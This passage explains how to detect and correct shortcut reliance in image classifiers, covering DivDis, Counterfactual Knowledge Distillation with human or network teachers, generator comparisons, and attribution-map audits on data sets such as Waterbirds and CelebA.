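For Waterbirds, the unlabelled data were the 1,199 images in the original validation set, 599 of which show a landbird on water or a waterbird on land. So DivDis does need minority examples, but nobody has to label them or know which ones they are.

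If the unlabelled images came from the same source as the training set, every rule that fits the labels would give the same answers on them, and there would be no disputed image to label. The unlabelled set also needs both of the missing combinations. If it contained landbirds on water but no waterbirds on land, a rule that predicts "waterbird" only when the bird is a waterbird and the background is water would agree with the correct rule on every image.

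The method also depends on the proportion of each combination of bird and background in the unlabelled data. In an unlabelled set as skewed as the original Waterbirds training set, the mutual information between bird and background is 0.37, so the penalty would push the heads away from the desired pair of rules. The same would happen if every unlabelled image showed a combination missing from the labelled data, because the two heads would always make opposite predictions. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) compared DivDis with a similar method, D-BAT, and found that the performance of both depended heavily on how often the spurious feature agreed with the label in the unlabelled data.

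When Lee and colleagues applied DivDis to pneumothorax, they selected unlabelled X-rays so that half showed a chest drain. Selecting them this way requires knowing about the drains and knowing which images contain them. The AUC for cases without a drain rose only from 0.717 to 0.737.

DivDis can also miss the core feature when several other features predict the label. In another test, each image combined four small pictures from different collections, and all four predicted the label perfectly in training. With four heads, the best accuracy was 99.4% for the easiest picture but 53.4%, barely above guessing, for the hardest. A network trained for the hardest picture alone reached 68.7%.

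### Making the missing examples

If nobody has photographs of the missing combinations, a developer can try to make them. Someone who already suspects the background can cut out the birds and paste them onto other scenes, as the creators of Waterbirds did. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), the method that did best in the comparison with ten images per minority group, doesn't require anyone to name the feature first. It was introduced by Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*, and works as follows:

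1. Take a trained classifier and an image, and choose a label other than the image's own.
2. Use a generative model, which has learned what realistic images look like, to change the image until the classifier gives the chosen label. The result is a counterfactual image.
3. Show the original and the counterfactual to a teacher, who decides whether the core feature has changed.
4. If it has, give the counterfactual the new label. If not, keep the original one.
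5. Add the counterfactual to the training data, retrain the classifier and repeat.

Suppose a classifier uses only the background. To change its prediction for a landbird on land to "waterbird", the generator only has to replace the forest with water. The teacher still labels the image "landbird" because the bird is unchanged. This adds a correctly labelled landbird on water, a combination missing from the original data. Applying the same process to a waterbird on water adds the other missing combination, a waterbird on land.

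The procedure can also test for shortcuts. Feedback accuracy is the share of counterfactuals made from validation images in which, according to the teacher, the core feature has changed. If the teacher finds such a change in only 10 out of 100, the classifier changed its answer in the other 90 without a change in the core feature, which is direct evidence that it relies on something else.

In 2023, Bender and colleagues tested CFKD under complete correlation. The task was to recognise blond hair in CelebA, and the artificial spurious feature was a copyright tag, a change in brightness or a change in colour. CFKD raised accuracy on data without the correlation, which had been as low as 50%, closer to the teacher network's 91%. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) reports that CFKD remained effective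 on the artificial squares and the smiling faces when the minority groups were empty. Both papers show these results in charts without printed values.

### Where the teacher's knowledge comes from

In most of these experiments, the teacher was again a network trained on data without the correlation. For the blond-hair task, those data contained all four combinations in equal numbers, including thousands of minority examples, while the classifier's own training data had none. Bender and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that such a teacher is unsuitable for real use, because a developer who had those data should train the classifier on them directly.

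A human teacher is therefore the more relevant case, but there is less evidence for it. In 2023, people gave results similar to the network's in one experiment with complete correlation, where brightness was the spurious feature. In 2025, a human teacher also improved the classifier on the squares, although the correlation was weaker. With a teacher that accepted or rejected images at random, that classifier did no better than chance, so the improvement came from the teacher's judgement rather than the extra images.

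Some tasks, unlike judging hair colour, require an expert. CFKD began with a classifier for the growth stage of ovarian follicles in rats. The stage depends on the layers of cells around the egg, but the counterfactual images changed the size of the follicle instead. An expert would recognise size as the wrong feature, but a teacher who believed that it defined the stage would have approved the shortcut. After three rounds with 100 images each, the generator began to remove the cells. This result is only qualitative, because there were no data without the correlation to test on.

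### When the edit changes too much

An edit may change the core feature as well as the spurious one. In CFKD, the label will still be right if the teacher notices the change, but the image may be hard to judge. Bender and colleagues say that in some of their own examples it isn't obvious what changed. Discarding such images is safer for testing, because an error on an ambiguous image is weak evidence of a shortcut.

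A more serious problem arises if the generator has learned the same correlation as the classifier. A generator that has only seen landbirds on land and waterbirds on water may change the bird whenever it changes the background. The edited image then falls in the other filled cell, and the empty cells stay empty. The teacher would correctly accept every such image, so feedback accuracy would be 100% even for a classifier that used only the background.

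In the 2023 experiments, the generator had trained on the completely correlated data and could still blur the copyright tag without changing the hair. But a tag in the corner is easy to separate from hair, and natural features may be harder. The 2025 paper mentions generators that only swap the majority groups, and compares several generators on data with a strong but incomplete correlation. The table gives average group accuracy.

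| Generator | Camelyon17 | Smiling | Squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (uncorrected) | 55.3% | 51.4% | 51.1% |
| SCE | 78.7% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| FastDiME | 50.8% | 60.6% | 88.1% |
| DiME | 48.4% | 62.1% | 51.1% |
| ACE | 55.3% | 79.4% | 51.1% |

Only SCE, which some of the same researchers designed, helped on all three data sets. A developer without minority examples can't measure average group accuracy, so they have to inspect the edited images to see whether the generator works. If each edit changes both the bird and the background, the generator is unsuitable.

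Cutting and pasting avoids this problem because the bird stays the same, but the edits leave traces and add no new birds. All versions of one bird are near-duplicates, so a tester should put them all in either the training data or the test data. New photographs avoid both problems, and fewer than twenty can be enough to detect a large drop.

### What attribution maps can show

Attribution maps, such as the heat maps and relevance maps mentioned earlier, work for any image, including one that the network classifies correctly, so they might seem to make minority examples unnecessary. In August 2026, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, presented an advanced version of this approach, which compares the maps of three networks:

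- the network under audit
- an attribute network, which predicts the suspected spurious feature
- a reference network, which predicts the label after training on roughly balanced data.

They divide each map into a grid and rank the cells by their contribution. If *u*, *v* and *w* are the ranks for the three networks in this order, the shortcut score of an image is

$$\rho_{\text{sc}} = \text{corr}\big(r_{u|w},\, r_{v|w}\big)$$

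Here *r<sub>u|w</sub>* is what remains of *u* after removing the part that a linear function of *w* can predict, and *r<sub>v|w</sub>* is the same remainder for *v*. A high score means the audited network and the attribute network emphasise the same regions more than the reference network's map would explain. The method then groups images with similar maps, because a shortcut may appear in different places in different images.

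On CelebA, the maps for the label concentrated on the hair, and those for the shortcut concentrated on lower parts of the image. The researchers also used the maps to weaken shortcut regions and strengthen task regions inside the network. For one type of network, this eventually reduced the gap between the best and worst groups on Waterbirds from 41.6 points to 23.9.

But the method needs many minority examples. For Waterbirds, the audited network had trained on 100 images from each minority group, while the reference and attribute networks had trained on 2,500 from each. The error rates also came from balanced test sets. If the correlation were complete, the label and the spurious feature would match in every training image, so the reference and attribute networks would learn the same task. Subtracting one map from the other would then leave only random differences between two training runs.

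A person can still inspect the audited network's own attribution map without minority examples. If the map highlights the water but not the bird, that is a good reason to suspect that the network relies on the background. Inspection works best when the core and spurious features are in different places. For the follicles, heat maps showed that the classifier was not using the expected cells, but they didn't show that it was using size. Bender and colleagues note that attribution maps can also miss reliance on colour, and can't highlight a feature that is absent.

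Achara and colleagues found similar limits. Weakening the shortcut regions did not reliably reduce the gap on the tissue images or on photographs of skin lesions, where the source of an image can affect its colour and texture throughout. They also warn that a region's high contribution to the shortcut score doesn't prove that the network used it, because the score also rises when two networks both attend less to a region than expected. A tester therefore still has to edit a suspicious region to confirm that the network uses it.
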